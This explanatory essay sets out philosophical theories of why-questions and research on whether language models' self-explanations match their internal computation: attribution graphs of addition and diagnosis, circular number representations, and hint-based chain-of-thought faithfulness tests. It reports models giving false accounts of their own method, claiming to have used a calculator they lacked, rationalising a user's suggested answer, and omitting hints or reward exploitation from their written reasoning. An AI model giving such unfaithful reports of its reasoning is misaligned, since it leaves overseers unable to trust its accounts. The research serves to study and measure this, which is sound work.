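# Mechanistic and reason-giving answers to "why" questions about AI outputs

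## What a "why" question can ask for

An explanation of an AI output answers the question of why the system produced it. Computer scientists have tried to build such answers into their programs since the expert systems of several decades ago, and the field is now called explainable AI. There are two broad kinds of answer. A mechanistic answer identifies the internal computational steps that produced the output. A reason-giving answer cites considerations, such as the symptoms that supported a diagnosis or the unpaid bills that counted against a loan.

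People explain one another's behavior largely by giving reasons. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey that draws on over 250 social science publications, reports the argument that people will expect the same of machines because they attribute human-like traits to them. An engineer with a faulty program may have little use for such reasons, because she wants to know which part to change. She and a user both ask "why?", and much of the difficulty in answering them comes from the word not specifying which kind of explanation they want.

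### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that continues a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. Layer l computes a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where f⁽ˡ⁾ is the layer's calculation and a⁽⁰⁾ is the input. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for each new token.

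What each layer does depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training rather than by a programmer. A large model has billions of them. In the first phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Later phases use examples of good answers, and rewards for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Developers normally leave the weights unchanged while the model is in use.

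Anyone who has a model's weights can read off every number in its calculation, which nobody can do with a brain. But the numbers aren't labeled, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the internal activity that they can give a meaning, such as "this text is in French". The meaning they give may be wrong. Many models also write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before the answer. When a user asks a model why it wrote something, the model produces its reply, a self-report, token by token like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reply describes the computation behind the earlier output.

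### Topic, contrast and relevance

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen (1980) argued in *The Scientific Image* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He analyzed a why-question as a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩. The topic P is the fact that the asker wants explained. The contrast class X is a set of alternatives that includes P, and the asker wants to know why P came about rather than the others. The relevance relation R determines what sort of thing can count as an answer, such as an earlier event, a motive or a function. Someone who asks "Why P?" usually states only P, and the context supplies X and R.

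His example for the contrast class is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the asker means the apple rather than some other fruit in the garden, "because he was hungry" is a bad answer. It is a good one if the asker means eating the apple rather than handing it back to Eve. Garfinkel (1981), in *Forms of explanation*, made the same point with the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that is where the money is. The priest wanted to know why he robs rather than earning an honest living. Sutton explained why he robs banks rather than, say, corner shops. (The story is apocryphal, according to Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a blog post on the philosophy of explanation.)

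Some contrastive "why" questions have no answer. A mother asks why her eldest son, but none of his brothers, has paresis, a late effect of syphilis. The answer is that he had syphilis and left it untreated. But if every member of his country club has the same medical history, there is no answer to why he has paresis rather than another member. Similarly, when a language model gives two tokens nearly equal probability and one is picked by chance, there is no answer to why that token appeared rather than the other, beyond the random draw.

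Changing R also changes the question. "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" can be answered "because the heart pumps it through the arteries" or "to bring oxygen to the tissues". The first answer gives a cause and the second a function, and someone who wants one will find the other irrelevant. In a case van Fraassen adapts from Aristotle, a father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This reply is impudent if the father wondered whether guests were coming, but it is what he needs to know if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit.

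On this analysis, someone who answers "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A" claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A stands in relation R to P and X. It follows that some why-questions should be corrected instead of answered. Van Fraassen imagines someone asking why he got up at seven. If the asker wants the events that led to his getting up, the answer is that the milkman's clatter woke him. If the asker wants a motive, the clatter doesn't answer the question, and van Fraassen would say that he had no reason, really, and got up from habit.

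Van Fraassen takes a related example from Norwood Russell Hanson, about a death on the road. The physician gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, the barrister as the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and the civic planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. All four may be right, but combining their answers does not produce a better one. The planner considers what would have happened with the same brakes and a clear view, while the carriage-builder considers what would have happened with different brakes and the same shrubbery.

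Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that a theory of explanation cannot rest on pragmatics alone. If R may be any relation, then the position of the planets at a man's birth explains his death to an asker interested in astrology. Van Fraassen did require that a factor be scientifically relevant before context could select it. Kitcher and Salmon replied that constraints strong enough to rule out such cases would commit him to an objective virtue in theories beyond their fit with the phenomena, a virtue he denied theories have. This is a bigger problem for his empiricism than for the use of his scheme on AI outputs, where the asker's interests only select among factors that already bear on the output.

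Philosophers also disagree about whether every why-question has a contrast. *Discussion: The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* argues that the contrast reading is equivalent to the older reading, on which the question is simply about P, once both are properly understood. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that plain questions are asked out of curiosity and call for an unbroken causal story, while contrastive ones arise when something unexpected has happened. People tend to question a machine when it has surprised them, so contrastive questions matter most here, and they are often easier to answer. In Miller's running example, a program that sorts pictures of arthropods, six legs are enough to explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider", but explaining why it chose "beetle" without a contrast would also require citing the eyes, wings and stinger.

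Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, turned van Fraassen's R into a procedure for software designers. The designer first finds out what users would accept as an explanation, then builds a component that produces it or shows that no component can. For example, a chemist using a network that classifies molecules may want to know which part of a molecule drove the classification. R is then the relation between a structure and its substructures. Naik and Turán admit that getting users to say what they want may not be easy.

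### Guessing the contrast

Askers seldom state the contrast, so whoever answers has to infer it. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people do this in a 2026 experiment at Stanford University, reported in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*. They wrote 15 short scenes, three versions each of five scenarios, and divided 200 people in the United States into four groups. In one scenario, Sally opens a window after the reader has learned whether she or Frank wants cooler air and whether the air conditioning would work better. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose whether the asker meant why Sally rather than Frank, why open it rather than not, or why the window rather than the air conditioning.

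The other groups never saw the why-question, and their judgements served as possible predictors of the choice. One group read the scene without learning what Sally did and picked what could happen next (prior expectation). Another learned what she did and picked the alternative closest to it (closeness). The last group also learned what she did and picked what could have happened instead (hindsight expectation).

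Hindsight expectation predicted the choice of contrast best, accounting for 67 per cent of the variation across scenes and options, compared with 37 per cent for closeness and 33 per cent for prior expectation. Because the measures overlap (prior and hindsight expectation correlate at 0.86), that comparison alone would be weak support for the result. Hindsight expectation was also the best predictor in a second analysis, of the individual choices, where prior expectation predicted worse than assuming equal odds for the three options.

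Besch and Gerstenberg think the event itself changes which alternatives seem plausible. In the version where only Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning is the better way to get it, the scene is ambiguous before Sally acts. Once she has opened the window, a reader may infer that she is hot too, or wants to do Frank a favour, and then wonder why she did not turn on the air conditioning.

Four language models did the same task 50 times for each question, replying with a single letter. GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1-70B chose contrasts that partly followed their own hindsight judgements. The link was weaker in Mistral-7B and absent in Qwen2.5-7B. In the analysis of individual choices, none of the three measures predicted any model's choices better than assuming equal odds. Llama's most frequent choice matched the human favourite in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2's in 10, and those of the two small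 models in 6 and 5. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who put why-questions to a chatbot may have to spell out the contrast. This advice is easy to follow and probably good. The result is weak evidence about newer systems, since these models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. The human results also have limits, since participants chose from ready-made options and could not hear which word the asker stressed.

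### Asking for an agent's reasons

One choice of R restricts what the question can be about. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe described a sense of "why?" in which the answer gives the agent's reason for acting. On her view, an action is intentional if the question applies to it in this sense. If a man is asked why he is working a pump, he might give his reason by answering "to fill the cistern." If he answers "I wasn't aware that I was doing that," the question doesn't apply. It still applies if he answers "for no particular reason," just as the question of how much money someone has in his pocket still applies when the answer is "none." The question doesn't apply to a sneeze, which has causes but isn't done for a reason in Anscombe's sense.

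A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acted on. A justifying reason supports the action, whether or not it played any part in it. If a doctor prescribes the right drug because its maker pays her, the payment is her motivating reason, while the drug's trial results are a justifying reason. Miller makes a similar distinction for software, where a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it.

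Miller also reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why". "How come?" asks for the process that led to something, and "what for?" asks for a reason. Physics explains how planets came to be round, but they are not round for a reason. People design ball bearings to be round for a reason, which belongs to the designers and not to the ball bearings. This is easy to forget when the designed object writes in the first person.

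Dennett is better known for describing three stances that people take when they explain or predict what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a chess computer works from its circuits and the laws of physics. If she takes the design stance, she ignores the circuits and assumes the program will do what it was built to do. If she takes the intentional stance, she treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and asks what such a player would do. This is usually the only practical way for an opponent to predict the next move. The design stance fits language models awkwardly, because training set their weights and no engineer has a plan showing what a given part is for. People easily take the intentional stance towards these models, though philosophers dispute whether its success in prediction would show that such systems have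 reasons.

### One email, five answers

Suppose a choir's treasurer writes to a member, "Final reminder. Your fee is due today, please pay here." The link leads to a payment page with a new address. The member's mail provider uses a language model as its spam filter. The model reads the message and outputs the word "spam", although the message is genuine. The table gives five answers to the question "Why did the model output 'spam'?"

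| Kind of answer | What it names | The answer here | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Internal steps of the computation | One feature for urgent demands and another for unfamiliar links became active, and together they raised the probability of "spam" | The engineer who maintains the filter |
| Training | Data or rewards that shaped the model | Users had reported thousands of messages with a deadline and a payment link, and the provider trained the model on those reports | The team that chooses the next training data |
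| Counterfactual | A change in the input that would have changed the output | With a link to the choir's own website, the message would have gone through | The treasurer, who has 40 more reminders to send |
| Justifying reason | A consideration that supports the output | Urgent demands for payment through an unknown link are often fraudulent | The member, who wonders whether to heed the warning |
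| Motivating reason | The consideration on which the agent acted | The filter acted on the risk that the message was a fraud | Someone who wants to judge the filter's conduct, or to foresee what it will do with other mail |

All five answers can be true together, but each depends on different facts, so any one can be false while the others are true. The mechanistic answer is false if those features were active but did not affect the output. The training answer is a claim about history that is hard to check, because other messages in the data might have taught the model the same lesson. Only training a second model without the reports would settle it. The counterfactual answer can be right even if the treasurer knows nothing about the filter's internals. Other counterfactual answers could also be right, since deleting the word "final" might have worked as well. A helpful one names a change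 the treasurer can make.

The justifying reason does not depend on the filter. Payment demands with unknown links would be just as suspicious if the filter had chosen at random. This makes justifying reasons easy to supply after the fact, and a program that writes fluent text can supply them for nearly any output, including a mistaken one like this. For the risk of fraud to be a motivating reason, it must have made a difference to the output, and the filter must be the kind of thing that acts on considerations. If the filter is not that kind of thing, van Fraassen's correction applies, and the output had plenty of causes but no motive. The provider still had a reason for installing the filter, which was to protect customers, but an answer that cites this reason is about the provider.

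The contrast class matters as much here as it did for Adam. The treasurer may be asking why the filter marked the message as spam rather than letting it through. But if the choir's secretary sent a reminder with the same words and a different link, and it arrived, the treasurer may be asking why only one of the two messages was blocked. The urgent wording doesn't explain that difference, because both messages had it.

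### Faithful answers, and how to test for them

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. Suppose the filter flagged the email because its footer contained an odd character that happened to be common in messages users had reported. "The message demanded urgent payment" would then be a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and most readers would find the faithful one absurd. Asking readers which explanation they find better therefore measures only plausibility.

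Miller observes that if an explanation is meant to win trust, a less likely but more convincing one might serve better than the true cause. That is bad for a user who wants to know whether to rely on the system, because an explanation that would persuade her whether the output was good or bad doesn't help her tell which it is.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful means testing a causal claim, which a correlation can't establish. Suppose the engineer finds that a certain feature is active in nine out of ten messages that the filter marks as spam. The feature may cause the verdict. Or an earlier layer may detect a suspicious sender, which both activates the feature and separately raises the probability of "spam". The correlation would be the same in either case. To distinguish them, the engineer switches the feature off, leaves everything else before that point unchanged, and lets the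 rest of the calculation run. If the verdict stays the same, the feature didn't cause it for that message, unless another part of the network compensated for the change.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set this out on three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their paper, *Position*, is about the evidence needed to support claims about the inside of language models. Its example is a model's refusal of harmful requests, where y is whether the model refuses and h is its internal activity at some layer.

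Claims about how a layer's activity h relates to refusal fall into three levels, and evidence from a lower level does not justify a claim at a higher one. At the level of association, a researcher finds that h predicts refusal: p(y | h) differs from p(y). She can read refusal off the layer, but she has not shown that the layer causes it. At the level of intervention, she replaces h with a chosen value h̃ and measures p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks that she set the value herself instead of waiting for it to occur. If refusals become more or less frequent, h has an effect under the conditions she tested, but there may be other mechanisms, and the effect may not hold for new kinds of attack. At the counterfactual level, she asks what change in h would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its defences.

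Joshi and colleagues say that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. One example is software that writes a short description of what a feature stands for, then scores the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active. The score shows only an association, and it can be high even for random structure. It is better evidence if a behaviour disappears when researchers remove a group of components, but this still does not prove that the behaviour is located only in those components.

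Claims about single cases matter most to people like the treasurer, and they are hardest to establish when they concern an internal change that nobody has tried. A change to the input is easier to test. The provider can run the message through the filter again, changing only the link, and compare the probability of "spam" before and after. Comparing probabilities also rules out a random draw as the cause of the difference. If the probability falls sharply, the treasurer has a true counterfactual answer about the link, but the engineer still does not know which internal steps responded to it.

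## A sum and a diagnosis: how the model got its answer and how it says it did

Some people who ask why a model gave an answer only want to understand how the model works, and have nothing to repair or contest. Simple arithmetic is a good place to start, because the right answer is beyond dispute and most people can describe a way of reaching it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. The researchers work at Anthropic, the AI company that released Haiku in October 2024.

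The model gives 95 without writing out any working. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the model works on the size of the answer and on the last digit at the same time, along separate paths. By this account, it has not memorized the whole sum, and it does not use the method that schools teach, which adds the ones, carries the 1 and then adds the tens.

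### Two paths to 95

The first path is approximate. A feature for "add something near 57" feeds a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", and this feeds another for "the sum is near 92". The second path ignores the tens. It starts from features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9, which feed a feature for that particular pair of endings, and this in turn feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the two paths together settle on 95. (The full picture also has a path of middling precision.)

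The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in the addition table that children memorize. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explain why the model needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Let u(a) be what the first number contributes to the total and v(b) what the second contributes. Then

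[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" were active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Both brackets on the left would be above the threshold, so at least one on the right would be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. So no feature can recognize a sum directly from the two numbers, and the table entries supply the missing step.

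The entry for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995, which is the year the model predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### Attribution graphs

The evidence for the two paths comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output. Its main nodes are features, and each arrow shows the effect of one node on another. A graph of the model's own neurons, the small units that do much of the calculation, would be hard to read because a single neuron usually has many unrelated roles.

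The researchers therefore train a substitute model. A language model has attention layers, which move information between token positions, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each position. The substitute keeps the attention layers but replaces the neurons with 30 million features. The researchers train it to reproduce the original neurons' output while keeping few features active at once. On average, 235 are active for each token. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. For arithmetic, they were able to check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

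The substitute is an imperfect copy, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they fix the attention at the values it had in the original model. On that prompt the corrected substitute gives exactly the original's output. It is also simple enough for an exact accounting. The effect of feature s on a later feature t is

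A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The total input to t is the sum of these effects, including those from error nodes and from the tokens of the prompt. The researchers work backwards from "95", remove nodes that contribute little, and group by hand the features that play similar roles.

A substitute model may reach the same output by different steps, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model. In the addition case, they set one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the features for a final 6 or a final 9 weakened the whole last-digit path and left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number did the reverse.

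Suppressing the final 6 also changed the model's answer, to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But with the final 9 suppressed it answered 91, where the same logic would give 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The evidence that the two paths are separate is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of a particular digit.

These tests are easier to pass than they look. The technique holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues also usually tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the technique cannot guarantee.

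### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples in their paper are successes, and even for these they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The sum shows that a model can add in this way, but not how often language models work in ways that people can follow.

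Holding the attention fixed causes some of the failures. When asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this to a feature that is active after the letter B, but doesn't show how the model singled out 1945, because that step happens in the attention layers. Error nodes cause other failures. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse.

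Feature labels can also be wrong. From ordinary text alone, Ameisen and colleagues first thought a feature for 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5", which would also cover pairs such as 7 and 8. They found the mistake by checking every possible sum, but researchers cannot check every possible request for a feature labeled "harmful request".

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the method that works on openly available models. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups have rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings, mostly on small models. They also mention an extension that accounts for attention. The replications make it less likely that the findings depend on one laboratory's software, although they share the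 method's blind spots.

### "Why is it 95?" and "How did you get 95?"

After the model answered 95, the researchers asked how it got that. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. The researchers then traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as in the bare sum, so the different wording had not changed how the model added.

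The reply would be a good answer to "Why is it 95?" That question is about arithmetic, and the carrying procedure would prove the answer even if the model had guessed it, since 6 + 9 is 15, 30 + 50 is 80, and 15 + 80 is 95.

"How did you get 95?" is instead about what happened inside the model, and the reply answers it falsely. The reply is right that 6 and 9 determine the last digit. But the carrying procedure adds the ones before the tens, because there may be a 1 to carry. The model estimates the sum's size in parallel with finding the last digit, and the estimate survived when researchers suppressed the last-digit path. The graph is incomplete, so some carrying could happen in the parts it misses. Still, interfering with the paths it does contain changes the answer, and the reply doesn't mention an estimate near 92.

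The model wrote its reply as a history of what it had done, and a reader who took it that way would mispredict the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 answers 85, but when the researchers strongly suppressed the model's entry for 6 and 9, its answers spread over a range of about five numbers. One could still defend the reply as a valid method, since "How did you get that?" is often a request to show one's working, and a teacher who asks a pupil may want nothing more.

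Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating training texts in which people describe carrying, but it learned to do them because training adjusted its weights towards whatever internal method gave the right next token. The case itself doesn't test this explanation about training. Researchers could test it by training a model on texts that explain addition in some other way and seeing whether its account of itself changed while its method stayed the same.

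If Lindsey and colleagues are right, the model would have described carrying even if it had memorized the answer to 36 + 59, so its reply is no evidence of the method it used. Other self-reports may still be informative, and researchers have since tested self-reports in other ways. Lindsey and colleagues also conjecture that more advanced models may represent more of their own knowledge and abilities.

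### A diagnosis where the two answers agree

The same paper has a medical case in which the model's explanation of its answer is much more accurate. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chooses visual disturbances. It explains that the symptoms strongly suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder marked by high blood pressure, and that disturbed vision can signal that it is becoming severe.

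The word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt, but the graph contains features that are active in texts about the condition, some most strongly on the word itself. Features for the pregnancy contribute most to these, followed by features for the blood pressure and then those for the other symptoms. The preeclampsia features activate features for further signs of the disorder, including disturbed vision and protein in the urine, which match the model's two most probable replies. A weaker group of features represents a rival diagnosis, disease of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

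When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms also switched off. The model's most probable reply became a question about decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease.

Here the mechanistic answer and the reason-giving answer largely agree. The rationale cites preeclampsia, which the model represented before it replied, and without that representation it would have output a different question. Preeclampsia is therefore a good medical reason for the question and also made a difference to the output. However, the rationale cites the symptoms as a whole, whereas in the graph most of the influence comes from the pregnancy and the blood pressure. The rationale also cites the danger of severe disease, but the experiment did not test whether this affected the choice of question.

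The agreement also does not show that the model drew its rationale from its own internal state. It wrote the rationale after the reply, and medical texts link these symptoms to preeclampsia just as school texts link addition to carrying. The model may have given the textbook explanation both times, even though its computation matched that explanation only in the medical case. The paper's third kind of result is worse than either, since the model wrote that it had used a calculator to find a cosine when it had no calculator.

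Lindsey and colleagues call the medical case a single, brief case study with textbook symptoms and a clear-cut candidate diagnosis, and say that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. Another of their medical examples is much harder to interpret. A 45-year-old man has become tired and short of breath over a month, and his ankles swell. The model asks about chest pain and explains that such pain could indicate an acute heart condition and would change how urgent the case is.

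In this graph, the features for an acute heart condition receive only weak input from any of the symptoms in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues can't tell whether the model compared how likely chest pain would be under the competing diagnoses, or whether the danger of the acute condition influenced its choice. The rationale is medically sensible, and a doctor could judge the question on those grounds, but the graph doesn't adequately explain how the model chose the question.

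### Circles inside another model

A second team, led from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a quite different account of addition in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). They asked Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

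The model represents a number by its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at the angle 2πn/T, so numbers that differ by T share a position. The main circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the study, works through 6 + 8. On the circle of period 2 the answer is 0, because 14 is even. On the circle of period 5 it is 1 + 3 = 4, and on the circle of period 10 it is 14 − 10 = 4. The model does these small sums in parallel, and the positions together identify 14. Large circles are imprecise because neighboring numbers lie close together on them, as 13, 14 and 15 do on the circle of period 100. The small circles help tell such neighbors apart.

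Feucht and colleagues traced this work to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer. When they switched these off, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they switched off the layer's other neurons instead, accuracy fell only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons therefore do most of the layer's share of addition, though other layers have to supply their input and turn the result into a word.

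In another test, the researchers copied part of the model's internal activity from a question about months into an unrelated sum. When the activity came from "six months after August", the model tended to output 14, and sometimes 114. The researchers also copied activity from questions the model had got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63 per cent of these trials, the copied activity produced the correct sum, which is 30 for the October question. So for many wrong answers, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month. This explains such errors better than saying that the model is bad with dates.

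The study also shows how a pattern inside a model can mislead. Llama represents the months on a circle of twelve, but the researchers could not reliably find such a circle where the model combines the two inputs. It reappears only in later layers, after the sum is done, so its presence does not show that Llama finds February by moving six places around it.

This account also has gaps. To change the model's answer by moving numbers around the circles, the researchers had to make the circles many times larger than normal. Goodfire calls its story "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model turns 14 into February, and they don't claim that other models add in the same way.

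### Whether the accounts compete

Haiku seems to use a rough estimate and a table of last digits, while Llama seems to use circles. These are different models, so both accounts could be true, but the difference may also come from the methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a study of Llama-3.1-8B and two other models, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that numbers lie on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for overall size. The models add by rotating, because the angle for a plus the angle for b is the angle for a + b. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues observe that attribution graphs for the same task don't recover the helix and show table entries instead.

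They suggest two explanations. The first is that the substitute's training preserves the information in the original model but not its geometry, so the substitute may break a circle into separate pieces. The second is that an attribution graph covers only one prompt. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y, and researchers can see a circle only when they compare many sums.

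Much of one account can be translated into the other. "Numbers ending in 6 and 9 make a sum ending in 5" describes one case of addition on the circle of period 10. "The sum is near 92" resembles a position on a large, imprecise circle. Ameisen and colleagues partly accept this translation, describing their features as high- and low-precision versions of the rotation method. They also found features that don't fit that method, such as one for sums that begin with 9, so the rotation account may be incomplete.

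Two accounts at different levels conflict only if they predict different results for the same intervention on the same model. If the table entries are separate mechanisms, researchers could disable the one for 6 and 9 without affecting 7 + 8. If the entries are parts of one circle, damaging the neurons behind it should affect the last digit of many sums. The experiments on Haiku and Llama cannot show which is right, because no one has run both tests on one model with both methods.

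Until someone does, the choice depends on the question. The graph better explains why this prompt gave 95, and the circles better explain how a model adds in general. The carrying story cannot be defended in the same way, as a simpler description at a higher level, because it makes the tens digit depend on a 1 carried over from the ones, and the interventions on Haiku count against that.

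## A hinted exam answer: when the written reasoning leaves out the cause

Someone who wants to check what drove a model's answer can read its chain of thought. This works only if the chain of thought is faithful, and a reader often can't tell whether it is. Lindsey and colleagues give three short examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they examined using attribution graphs, as they did with the sum in the last section.

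To find the square root of 0.64, the model works from the square root of 64, which is 8. The graph also contains this step, so the written reasoning is faithful.

The other two problems need cos(23423), which the model can't work out directly. In one of them, the user claims they solved the problem by hand and got 4. The model writes that the cosine is 0.8, then does the last step, multiplying by 5, and gets 4. In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the 5 in the last step, so the model worked backwards to a cosine that would give the user's answer. A reader who saw only the written steps would take them as independent confirmation of that answer, and 0.8 is not far off (with the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755).

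Lindsey and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, the model's output moved away from 0.8. When they changed the number the user claimed to have got, the model consistently wrote a chain of thought that ended at the new number. In the square-root problem, a different suggestion sometimes made the model second-guess itself, but it always reached the correct answer.

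In the remaining case, the imaginary calculator from the last section, nobody suggests an answer and the graph shows no sign of a calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. It may still have done some computation that the graph doesn't show, such as favoring values near 1 or −1, where cosines are most common.

These are artificial examples, and the researchers had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why the model used the user's 4, because that happens in the attention layers. But anyone can change the user's number and see whether the answer changes to match, without access to the model's internals. Researchers have used such tests on many models.

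### Adding a hint to an exam question

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they gave models prompts with features that favored a particular answer, such as an answer attributed to an expert or worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. These features swayed the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning.

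Later versions mostly use multiple-choice exam questions. The researcher asks a question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. She keeps the case only if the model switches to the hinted option, and then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is

cases where the model switched and acknowledged the hint ÷ all cases where it switched

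The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so it is the obvious explanation for the switch. But a model that is unsure of the answer may answer differently from run to run and choose the hinted option by chance. The researcher would then wrongly criticize the written reasoning for omitting a hint that had no effect.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test, with six kinds of hint, to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had switched, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39 per cent. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it simply to be brief. Training that rewarded correct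 answers raised the rates only modestly before they leveled off. In another experiment, training led models to exploit hints for reward, and they mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Where the rates stand in 2026

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, excluding a sixth kind of hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought in each case treated the hint as a reason for the answer. Overall, 69.7 per cent did, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate.

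DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice the figure in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model's provider may have updated it in the meantime, so the higher score doesn't show that the model had become more open about its reasons.

The measured faithfulness rate depends on the scoring method, even when the answers are the same. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the 10,276 cases by three methods. A search for telltale phrases gave a rate of 74.4 per cent. When a panel of three language models also judged the cases that the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, gave a rate of 69.7 per cent. The table shows how far two of these methods differ for each kind of hint.

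| What the hint tells the model | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% |

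The gap for the expert's opinion arises because a model can mention a professor without treating the professor's opinion as a reason. The phrase search counts any mention, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. The methods also rank the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the phrase search and the panel but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared, and the higher figures of 2026 are not evidence of progress. By every method, though, every model sometimes left out a hint that had apparently changed its answer.

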